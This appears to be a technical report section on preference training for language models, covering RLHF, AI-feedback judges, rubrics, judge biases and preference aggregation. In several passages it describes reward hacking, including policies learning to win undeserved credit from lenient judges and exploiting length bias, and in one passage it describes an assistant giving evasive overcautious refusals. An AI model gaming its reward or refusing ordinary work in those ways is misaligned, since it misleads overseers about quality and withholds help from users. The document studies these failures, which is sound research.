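The number γ sets the weight of the pretraining text z. The model in the last column, usually called InstructGPT, recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it barely recovered on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, it recovered more, matching GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and coming within two points of it on DROP. Contractors liked the answers about as much with the pretraining text as without it.

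Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to where it started. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β one hundred times the usual value did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty is averaged over answers to customers' prompts, so it hardly constrains how the model handles a reading test. The pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, so including it adds terms to the objective for cases that the prompts left out.

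### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Developers still follow the order of InstructGPT's stages, but they have changed what happens in them. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model for European Portuguese whose developers stopped after DPO. They ran DPO on 478,000 preference pairs with β = 0.1, which took 12 hours on 64 graphics processors. They had added pairs for mathematics and instruction following after some scores fell, and they suspected that a reward model had been favouring answers that ignored the constraints in a prompt.

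*Olmo 3* uses all three stages to train the version that reasons before it answers. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.3 million demonstrations, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the reward comes from checks on the answer, such as whether a mathematical result is correct, and there is no KL penalty. Leaving out the penalty makes some sense, because a learned reward might become less accurate when the model's writing style changes, but a check against a known result does not.

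As a result, reinforcement learning and human preferences, which InstructGPT combined, are now often separate, and some developers drop preferences altogether. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, says that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to tasks that a program can check. Olmo 3's developers also trained experimental versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Training without preferences works for mathematics or code, but it does not help with the tenant's email, for which no program can determine the right answer.

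Developers who train models on preferences usually do so more than once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams using RLHF keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts.

The word "preference" is also used more loosely now. In InstructGPT, it meant that a person had read both answers and picked one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how Olmo 3's developers made 125,000 of their pairs. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote the "preferred" answer, and one with 0.6 billion wrote the "rejected" one. The developers labeled these pairs on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better, so nobody had to compare the two.

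## Feedback from AI systems and written principles

Olmo 3's developers labelled many of their pairs without anyone comparing the answers. A more common way to save people's time is to have a language model read both answers and choose, which researchers call reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The reward model, its loss and the reinforcement learning can all stay the same, and only the source of the choices changes. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the subject statistically, a model's preferences stand in for a person's:

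$$P_{\text{human}}(a \succ b \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(a \succ b \mid x)$$

Using a language model to judge answers is cheap, and developers can write down the criteria it should apply. But training then rewards whatever answers the judging model rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known early version came from Anthropic. Its researchers had trained an assistant on crowdworkers' judgements about harm, and it often refused to discuss controversial questions because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. There were also tens of thousands of labels, so nobody could read them and work out what behaviour they encouraged overall. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels about harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution", but kept human labels for helpfulness.

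The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When one prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it wrote a critique explaining that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they asked it to revise the answer, and the new version advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

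The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the prompts and revised answers, without the critiques. They also included ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful.

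The published wifi example ends there, but suppose the fine-tuned model then writes two new answers. Answer A refuses in one line, while answer B refuses, explains why and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A separate feedback model receives the prompt, both answers and a principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token, say 80% for B, serve as the label.

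Bai and colleagues trained the reward model on that probability instead of recording a plain win for B. If Δ is B's score minus A's, the loss on this pair is:

$$L = -0.8 \log \sigma(\Delta) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.8, which means that B scores ln 4, or about 1.39, higher. Training on probabilities gave much better results than recording only which answer won. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, it was nearly always close to certain, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With B's probability limited to 60%, the target gap would be only about 0.41.

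The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. As with InstructGPT, reinforcement learning then adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers would score higher with the reward model. For the wifi prompt, this would make answers like B more likely.

Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. But Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, an instruction that the workers who labelled the older training data had not received. Some of the new model's advantage probably came from this change in instructions rather than from replacing people with a model.

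Written principles are much easier to change than human labels. With too much training, the model became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy answers, which seemed to help. If they had used human labels, they would have had to collect new ones.

### A direct comparison with human labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels under the same conditions. They had Google's PaLM 2 L relabel pairs that humans had already compared for three tasks, then trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, with each set of labels. Human raters compared the results on about 2,000 inputs, with three raters for each. In the table, the baseline is the same small model after supervised fine-tuning only.

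| | Baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | | 73% | 71% |
| The same, corrected for length | | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

Raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful replies, neither significantly different from half. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The models are now old, and people can judge a short summary fairly easily, so these results may not extend to work that needs an expert.

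A judge also did not have to be larger than the model it was training. Only 62.7% of PaLM 2 XS's labels matched people's choices, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, but raters still preferred the summaries from the model trained with the smaller judge to the baseline's 68% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the reward model and had PaLM 2 XS score each reply's helpfulness directly from 1 to 10. The judge was the same model they were about to train. Raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time, which suggests that even a small model can recognise better answers than it usually writes.

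### Rubrics

A comparison records which answer is better overall but not why. A rubric breaks this judgement into separate criteria written for a particular prompt. In the version by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a strong model writes 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and gives each a weight w. A judge then decides whether the answer meets criterion j, with c_j equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't:

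$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A shorter rubric for the tenant's email to her landlord might include naming the broken boiler (weight 1.0), giving times when someone is home (0.7), being polite (0.3) and avoiding threats (0.9). The draft that politely asks for the boiler to be repaired but gives no times would score 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. The draft that complains at length without mentioning the boiler could still score 0.31 for avoiding threats.

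Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, which has its own rubrics written by physicians. When the judge gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. Also showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and using a rubric based on the reference raised it to 35.9%. The best method showed the judge the rubric but asked for a single mark, because fixed weights for the rubric's criteria were hard to set well.

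This probably overstates the general benefit, since the test also used rubrics and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the main evaluations. But rubric training also improved results on a multiple-choice science test, by up to a relative 7%, so the gain was not only due to the form of the test.

Rubrics measure only whether an answer meets the listed criteria, so they miss any fault that nobody listed. An answer can include every required fact about a medicine and then add a false one without losing points.

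### Longer written specifications

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they called a fairly ad hoc way, and each was only a sentence or two long. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much longer documents about how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic still calls a constitution. A long document can give reasons for its rules, set priorities between them and work through difficult cases. If a judge uses such a document to score answers, the scores measure how well the answers fit the judge's interpretation of the text.

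That interpretation can go wrong even when the principle is sensible. One of the 2022 principles concerned whether an answer was suitable for young children. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised its answer to someone who wanted to steal from a grocery store. Its fourth critique was that frank talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, and its fourth revision no longer mentioned the law. Nothing in the prompt suggested that a child had written it. A longer document could explain when the rule about children applies, but the judge would still have to decide whether it applies to a given conversation. Readers also can't tell from a judge's score whether the document's rules are good.

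### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running code against a set of tests. Gunjal and colleagues point out that this is a rubric with a single criterion, checked by a program instead of a model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that such rewards are precise but require a verifiable right answer.

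Program checks can miss errors they don't test for. For example, if a function for identifying leap years is tested only on 2023 and 2024, code that just checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, although it gives the wrong answer for 1900. Checking only the final answer also gives full marks for a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise such reasoning in mathematics. It also reports a study in which program checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone.

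According to Zhao and colleagues, models that learn from their own answers can get feedback from preferences, constitutional rules, tests or verifiers. Developers can therefore use a program to check answers when a right answer exists, and a judge for the other questions, whose answers are the hardest to check.

### What judges get wrong

Many AI judges favour an answer because of its position. In the standard test, described in *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judge compares two identical answers, so any preference for the first or second must come from their order. Lee and colleagues instead showed judges pairs of different answers in both orders. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and PaLM 2 XS in 56%. The larger model mostly favoured the first answer and the smaller one the second, so the same correction would not work for both.

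Newer judges still have this problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges rating overall quality picked whichever answer came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. They also tended to favour length. When people called two answers equally good but the judge did not, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers considerably more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B slightly less than people did.

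A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) controls for quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. If the model that wrote an answer ranks it first and other judges rank it third on average, the two-place difference counts as self-preference. Choosing a judge from another company may not avoid the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, and favour models from their own family even when using rubrics.

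A judge may also have to grade an answer to a problem it can't solve. It then has little to go on except how fluent and confident the answer sounds. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Gunjal and colleagues got better training results when they gave the judge a reference answer, as one would expect if the judge couldn't always work out the answer itself. A judge that can solve the problem may still grade badly. GPT-4o, for example, preferred a style-tuned model's answers to more accurate ones on grade-school maths problems that it could almost certainly have solved.

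### A measurement from 2026

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's errors end up in the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference in scores came from the judges.

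Before training, the researchers compared several judges with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts in each subject. The table gives percentages of all the criteria judged.

| Judge | Subject | Agreed with panel | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
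| | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medicine | 61.9 | 37.1 | 1.0 |
| | Science | 67.5 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

The weaker judges were mostly too generous, and training makes answers that win undeserved credit more common. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

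GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. For example, a judge might accept a dose alone when the criterion also asked for the reason for it. They also credited answers for things they hadn't stated and accepted claims that were only roughly on the topic.

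The rubrics were still flawed even with a better judge. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, and under 9% to avoiding faults or getting facts right.

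This does not always happen. In *Autorubric* (2026), answers became a third shorter during training on expert-curated criteria. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was also made up of models, which could share the judges' errors, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of judge and subject, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

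### Why more labels do not remove a shared error

The case for AI feedback is strong when people can say what they want but lack the resources to label enough examples. A model can apply the same written rule to hundreds of thousands of pairs, and anyone can read the rule. Using a model also spares people from reading large amounts of harmful text. Models' judgments often match people's reasonably well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found that GPT-5-nano agreed with human annotators on 62–80% of items, while the annotators agreed with each other on 69–77%.

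An agreement rate does not show whether the disagreements follow a pattern, however. Suppose two answers are equally good and differ only in length, so an ideal judge would choose the longer one half the time. If the actual judge chooses it with probability p, the share of n independent labels that favour the longer answer has this expected squared error:

$$\underbrace{\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}_{\text{shared error}} + \underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{random error}}$$

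Only the second term shrinks as n grows. A careless judge who picks at random has p = ½, so the first term is zero and enough labels will give the right answer. With p = 0.687, the figure from *PRIMEAPE*, the measured share will usually fall between 60% and 78% with 100 labels, and between 67.8% and 69.6% with 10,000. The extra labels narrow the range but don't move it toward the correct value of 50%. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the longer answer about 0.79 higher for no good reason. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a model trained on such rewards may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving.

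Asking the same judge again does not correct a preference for long answers, because the preference would appear in every sample. Bai and colleagues gained a little accuracy by averaging five samples of a model's reasoning, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging samples lowered agreement with people. Using several different judges helps only if their errors differ. If three judges favour longer answers by 19, 12 and 5 percentage points, the average preference is still 12 points.

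Position bias is easier to correct than bias toward length or style, because swapping the order of the answers reverses it without any rewriting. Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge always chose the first position, the average would be 50–50, which is uninformative but not misleading.

People can share errors too, as the crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers did, but a developer can hire different people or give them new instructions. Labels from one model all come from the same parameters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses using a limited number of careful human labels to help correct a large number of AI ones. If people choose the longer of two similar answers 52% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 69% of the time, the developer knows roughly how much to adjust for the judge's preference for length. Lee and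 colleagues found that pooling human and AI labels without this kind of correction did no better than using human labels alone.

Such a correction works only for biases that someone has measured, and only on prompts similar to those that people labelled. Those people must also be able to recognise the right answer. For medicine, law and employment, Lee and colleagues still recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard, although their labels are among the most expensive to collect.

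## Which prompts, answers and judges preference data cover

Correcting an AI judge with human labels requires choosing whose labels to use. Someone also has to choose the prompts, the answers to compare and the instructions for judging. A model trained on the resulting preferences learns what counted as "better" under those choices.

### Four choices behind a comparison

To record a comparison, a developer takes a prompt x, gets two answers a and b, picks a judge j and gives the judge instructions g. The probability of a record in which a wins is a product of four factors:

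$$\Pr(x, a, b, j, a \succ b) = P(x)\; Q(a, b \mid x)\; J(j \mid x)\; P_g(a \succ b \mid x, j)$$

The preference distribution has four factors. P is the mix of prompts, Q determines which answers are compared, and J determines who judges them. The last factor is the probability that this judge, following g, prefers a.

Each factor would matter for the tenant's email about her boiler. If every draft in the data is polite, the reward model's score for a rude draft is a guess. Tenants and landlords may disagree about a draft that threatens to withhold rent. Judges told to favour short answers would be more likely to prefer the draft that only asks for a repair, while judges told to favour useful detail would be more likely to prefer the one that also says when someone is at home. If all the prompts ask for emails, the data does not directly constrain scores for computer code.

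### Who decided what was better for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues describe all four choices for InstructGPT. Most prompts came from customers using OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying its models, and none came from customers' finished products. For most of the project, customers had to join a waitlist, which began with OpenAI employees and so favoured people in their networks. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the instructions as English, and the true share may have been 99% or more.

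The contractors skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and usually those that needed expertise they lacked. This was sensible, since guesses would add noise, but it left few judgements on the prompts that are hardest to judge. Contractors could also mark two answers as equally good, but these ties were not used in training.

OpenAI hired the roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or older.

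The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed this order for the final evaluation, so InstructGPT's win rates reflect slightly different priorities from those its reward model learned.

Instructions to contractors can also have unintended effects. OpenAI told its contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for such answers.

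The InstructGPT paper includes a discussion headed "Who are we aligning to?", which concludes that the model reflects the preferences of OpenAI's contractors, researchers and customers. The paper does not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The contractors had not written the prompts and could only infer what each customer wanted. Customers' interests may also conflict with those of the people who use their products, as when a company wants to keep people on its platform for longer than they would like.

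### What an agreement rate can hide

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most pairs, so the training data rarely shows which pairs contractors would have disagreed about.

Suppose a share q of judges prefers the more popular answer to a prompt. Two judges who choose independently will agree with this probability:

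$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Average agreement of about 73% could mean that judges split 84 to 16 on every pair, or that they are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%. In the second case, more than half of the labels depend on which judge was assigned the pair. The two cases look much the same in a dataset with one label per pair.

This makes the reward model's accuracy hard to interpret. If contractors split 84 to 16 on every pair, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match 84% of individual labels. If they instead split evenly on some pairs and agreed on the rest, the same model would match only about 73%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of their own contractors' choices, which could therefore be far from the best possible result or very close to it.

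To test whether the reward models had learned individual habits, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy on the group left out was 69.6%, a drop of less than three points, so the models had mostly learned preferences that the team shared. But the group left out came from the same team, had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the result does not show how well the scores would predict the choices of customers, doctors or people who speak little English.

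OpenAI also hired unscreened new contractors from the same two companies. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did, and agreed with each other slightly more, 77.3% of the time. This is better evidence that the result does not depend on particular judges. It is still a fairly easy test, because GPT-3 often did not attempt the task, and people who disagree about tone or length can agree that an answer should attempt it.

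### Why InstructGPT beat FLAN and T0

Contractors labelled the customers' prompts by type:

| Type of request | Share of customers' prompts |
|---|---|
| Writing new text | 45.6% |
| Open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Questions with the needed information supplied | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

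InstructGPT's win rates of 78% and 79% against the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 were measured on prompts that were about 57% writing and brainstorming and about 18% classification and question answering. Public datasets instead emphasize classification and question answering, because a program can easily score a label or a short answer. Ouyang and colleagues add that it is hard to make public datasets as varied as real users' inputs.

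A win rate is an average over types of prompt. If type k makes up a share s_k of the test and a model wins w_k of the comparisons on it, the overall win rate is:

$$W = \sum_k s_k w_k$$

The mix of prompts can change a model's overall win rate even when the models and judges stay the same. Suppose a model wins 85% of comparisons on open-ended writing and 45% on classification. It wins 75% overall if three-quarters of the test is writing and the rest is classification, but only 55% if those proportions are reversed.

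InstructGPT's win rates therefore show that it suited OpenAI's customers better, not that its training data was better for every purpose. Ouyang and colleagues say that the broadest instruction-following model would be trained on both kinds of data. They also tested InstructGPT on prompts that customers had sent to the original GPT-3, which were less like instructions. Its advantage over GPT-3 hardly changed, so the advantage did not depend on prompts written for models like InstructGPT.

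### One score for people who disagree

A standard reward model sees the prompt and the answers but not who judged them. It therefore learns from an average over judges:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_j J(j \mid x)\, P_g(a \succ b \mid x, j)$$

If 60% of users always prefer a brief answer to a certain question and 40% always prefer a detailed one, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the brief answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. The scores would be the same if every user mildly preferred brevity and chose the brief answer 60% of the time, so the data can't show which of these is true.

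Training then turns the small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference model writes each kind of answer half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective multiplies the odds of a brief answer by e^4.05, or about 58. The model is then brief 98% of the time, and the 40% of users who want detail get it about once in 60 requests.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect. They took opinion survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 11 mixtures of these answers, from 0% to 100% from one group. When tested on the original wording of questions they had seen paraphrased in training, the models favoured the group that supplied more of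 the answers by more than the training data did. The models also moved toward that group on questions that training had not covered, but less strongly.

The calculation above cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning alone, which uses no reward, also exaggerated the imbalance. Ending with DPO also had a strong effect, while ending with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers, had the weakest. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, though they still followed the mixture. The questions were multiple choice, so the results may not extend to long answers, where a model can describe both views.

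### How hidden context changes the ranking

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, instructions or mood. The researchers proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers. This measure is called the Borda count and is also the basis of a voting rule.

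Under this rule, adding a third answer can reverse the ranking of the first two. For example, if the same users also rank a rambling answer, the 60% might rank the three answers brief, detailed, rambling, while the 40% rank them detailed, rambling, brief.

| Answer | Against brief | Against detailed | Against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
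| Rambling | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The detailed answer now has the highest average, even though 60% of users still prefer the brief one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results scores the detailed answer about 0.31 higher than the brief one and predicts that 58% of people prefer it. So the choice of candidate answers can affect which answer the reward model ranks first, even when no user's opinion changes.

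Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule can also reward dishonest judging. If the 60% pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's average would fall to 40% and the brief answer would win.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each person prefers the chosen answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students about college in the United States. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices removes this information, which slightly improves answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grants.

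The average benefit would be higher if the chatbot mentioned the grants, but no method can reliably determine this from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for the general case. They also proved that the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That is plausible for judges' passing moods but not for family income, which affects the value of some answers much more than others.

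They tested their theory on an Anthropic dataset in which judges compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher on 52.4% of prompts designed to provoke one. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so on 3.7%, but it predicted which answers people found helpful no better than chance. A model trained on both did so on 25.1%. It was not given the criterion judges had used for each pair, so it learned a compromise between the two.

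### How much averaging can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the loss from averaging can get. They assume that each user u assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and makes choices according to their own Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P_u(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(a) - u(b)]\big)$$

The number κ determines how closely choices follow values. (The paper calls it β, but this report already uses β for the KL penalty.) Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the trained model achieves.

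With κ = 5, suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority chooses A 99% of the time, and the majority chooses B 62% of the time. Each answer wins almost exactly half the comparisons, even though A's average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong but moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%, because the curve flattens out as preferences get stronger.

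If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below this limit:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

For κ = 5, the limit is about 2.5. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method is designed to find a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy the KL limit allows, without assigning scores to answers. For large κ, the worst case for RLHF and DPO is at least about twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with κ when the policy must stay close to a reference model.

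The exponential result requires most comparisons to involve an answer the reference model almost never produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but wrongly scores the answers the policy can choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether this can happen when the compared answers come from the reference model itself. InstructGPT was closer to that case, since most of its comparisons were between answers from models trained on demonstrations. All these results concern worst cases, so they do not show how much value deployed models lose.

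### Asking more people, or asking each user

One remedy is to recruit a wider range of judges. PRISM, a dataset that *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites, is meant to provide "participatory, representative and individualised human feedback". Wider recruitment can correct an unrepresentative sample, such as one with too few low-income students, but it does not help the 40% who want detailed answers, because even a representative sample would still produce a single score that favours brevity.

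Collecting several labels for each pair would at least reveal the disagreement, but five labels cost five times as much as one, or allow a fifth as many pairs on the same budget. Five labels are also too few to identify the majority preference reliably. If 60% of people prefer the brief answer, a random group of five will have a majority for the detailed one about 32% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wider when judges' choices conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores. Ranking this way also penalises any answer that some people strongly dislike, which is useful for dangerous requests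 but less so for a political essay.

A more direct solution is to tell the model what the user prefers. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on dilemmas with two opposed preferences, such as taking or avoiding risks, and stated in each prompt which preference to follow. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only one side chose correctly 85% of the time for that preference and 35% for the opposite one. Training on both sides raised these figures to 88% and 82%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the same method raised accuracy on one side from 58% to 78% but lowered it on the other from 74% to 72%.

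This approach needs a description of the user's preference or a record of their past choices. Such information raises privacy concerns and is unavailable for new users. Assigning people to groups requires less information but assumes that the members of a group agree. Ouyang and colleagues suggested group-specific models in 2022, but noted that someone would still have to decide which groups to include and how people could opt out. Such models could also affect people outside the group.

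Correcting an imbalance later may be harder than avoiding it at the start. Liu and colleagues took models that already favoured one group and trained them again on an equal mix of opinions. Supervised fine-tuning made them roughly neutral, but DPO left them close to where they started. DPO neutralised a strong preference only when a clear majority of examples came from the other side.

### Public voting sites

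Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote between answers from two anonymous models. It ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Unlike OpenAI's contractors, the voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted. But they chose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, so their prompts and tastes may not be typical of other users.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. They found that the Arena let a few companies privately test many versions of a model and choose which to release. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which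 had submitted its own models, and they disclosed this.

Unequal access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a model can adapt to the kinds of prompt and answer found on Arena, but not whether it improved for other users, because ArenaHard comes from the same source.

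The site's operators disputed parts of the study. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. The Decoder reported that the operators rank only the publicly released version of a model and deny that testing several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address the main concern, because a company can still choose the version that scores highest.

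Part of the gain from choosing the top-scoring version would be luck. If all 27 versions were equally good, the highest measured score would be about two standard errors too high on average. New votes after release could correct that. But if Arena voters actually prefer one version, its score will stay high as new votes come in, even if the qualities they like make little difference to other users.

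Showing some models more often can also affect the ranking. Gölz and colleagues proved that when pairs are chosen unevenly in certain ways, there is no limit to how much less useful the top-ranked model can be than another model on the list. This too is a worst case, but they consider it a concern because the Arena selects new and highly ranked models more often.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena, which confused users because it did not seem better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality", which may explain the discrepancy. Voters may have judged that version accurately, but its rank was a poor guide to the model that people could use.

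## What happens when a model is optimised against learned preferences

A reward model that predicts its judges' choices well can still steer the policy trained on it towards bad answers. Developers measure the reward model's accuracy on answers from earlier models, but training shifts the policy towards answers that score highly. Both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates therefore become more common. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the learned reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

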